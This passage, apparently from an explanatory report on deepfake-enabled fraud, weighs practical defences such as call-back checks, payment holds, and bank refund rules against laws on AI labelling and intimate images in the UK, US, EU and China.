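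Cryptography may help with part of this problem. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that would let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. A witness who posts a video could use one to show that their account isn't a bot. But real people post fakes too, so the credential wouldn't show that the video was genuine.

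The rules for using signatures may matter more than the technology. The court procedure from the University of Tehran would not normally count a missing provenance record against footage from a conflict. Newsrooms could adopt the same rule, but people scrolling through a feed probably won't.

### Calling back and waiting

A call-back check works however realistic the fake is. A payments clerk who is asked for $400,000 on a video call hangs up and calls her finance director on a number from the staff directory. If the director never asked for the money, the fraud fails. The clerk doesn't have to decide whether the video was real, so the check adds no false alarms. If the company requires a call for every large payment to a new account, she can also make the call without implying that she suspects her boss is a fake.

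The main cost of these checks is staff time. Suppose a company makes 2,000 payments a year to new or changed accounts, and each check takes five minutes at $40 an hour. That costs about $6,700 a year, which is worth paying if the checks would prevent a $400,000 theft more than once every 60 years. Checking only the 100 largest payments would cost about $330 a year, which is worth paying if it would prevent one such theft every 1,200 years.

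Families can also check a suspicious call by ringing the person's usual number. But a grandson may not answer his grandmother, and an impostor can explain this by claiming that the phone broke in an accident. A password agreed in advance would let her check without reaching him on his own phone, provided that she remembers to ask for it.

Call-back checks do little against investment scams, the largest source of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, because the victim usually wants to make the payment. There is often no one to call except the scammers, although a victim could check whether the company is licensed.

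A payment delay may help with these scams because it gives the bank or a relative time to intervene. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Scammers may respond by coaching victims on what to tell the bank. Delays also inconvenience honest customers, such as someone who has to pay a builder that day. But the bank can release a payment it was wrong to hold, so this mistake may be easier to correct than a newsroom's wrongful dismissal of a video it may never look at again.

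### What the law covers

Some laws deal with the theft rather than the fake video used to commit it. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to refund up to £85,000 per claim to customers tricked into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. The rules apply whether or not the fraudster used AI, so nobody has to prove there was a deepfake.

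The refunds cover individuals, charities and very small businesses, so a company the size of Arup would get nothing. Someone who lost £500,000, like the widow who thought she was talking to Jason Momoa, could recover at most £85,000 on one claim. Refunds may also make some customers less careful, though banks can refuse those who were grossly negligent. In the United States, the main federal protection covers transfers that somebody else makes without the customer's permission, so victims who send the money themselves usually have no right to a refund under it.

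The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish or threaten to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made images. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

This helps people who are harmed without any deception. The schoolgirl can have her picture removed, and because the law covers genuine pictures too, the platform doesn't have to work out whether hers is fake. Copies on her classmates' phones will remain. A platform facing a two-day deadline may also delete a genuine, lawful video after a false complaint instead of investigating. The removal rule covers only intimate images, though, so an official couldn't properly use it against a video of himself taking a bribe.

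Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative tools to put machine-readable marks in their output, and people who use AI to make deepfakes, including realistic fakes of events, to disclose that they did so. Rijsbosch and colleagues note a four-month grace period for systems already on the market, which ended on 2 December.

These duties mostly address honest confusion, such as when viewers mistake an AI-made flood for a real one. A fraudster posing as a finance director won't add a label. The disclosure duty also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could include many who post AI videos on social media. More than two dozen US states have laws on political deepfakes at election time, but most of those laws require only disclosure, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

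Pawelczyk and colleagues report that China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, penalise both removing an AI label and labelling human-made content as AI-generated. A platform that labelled a genuine bribery video as AI-generated could therefore face a penalty. But the rule concerns labels, so it would not cover the planning official, who only had to say that the video was fake.
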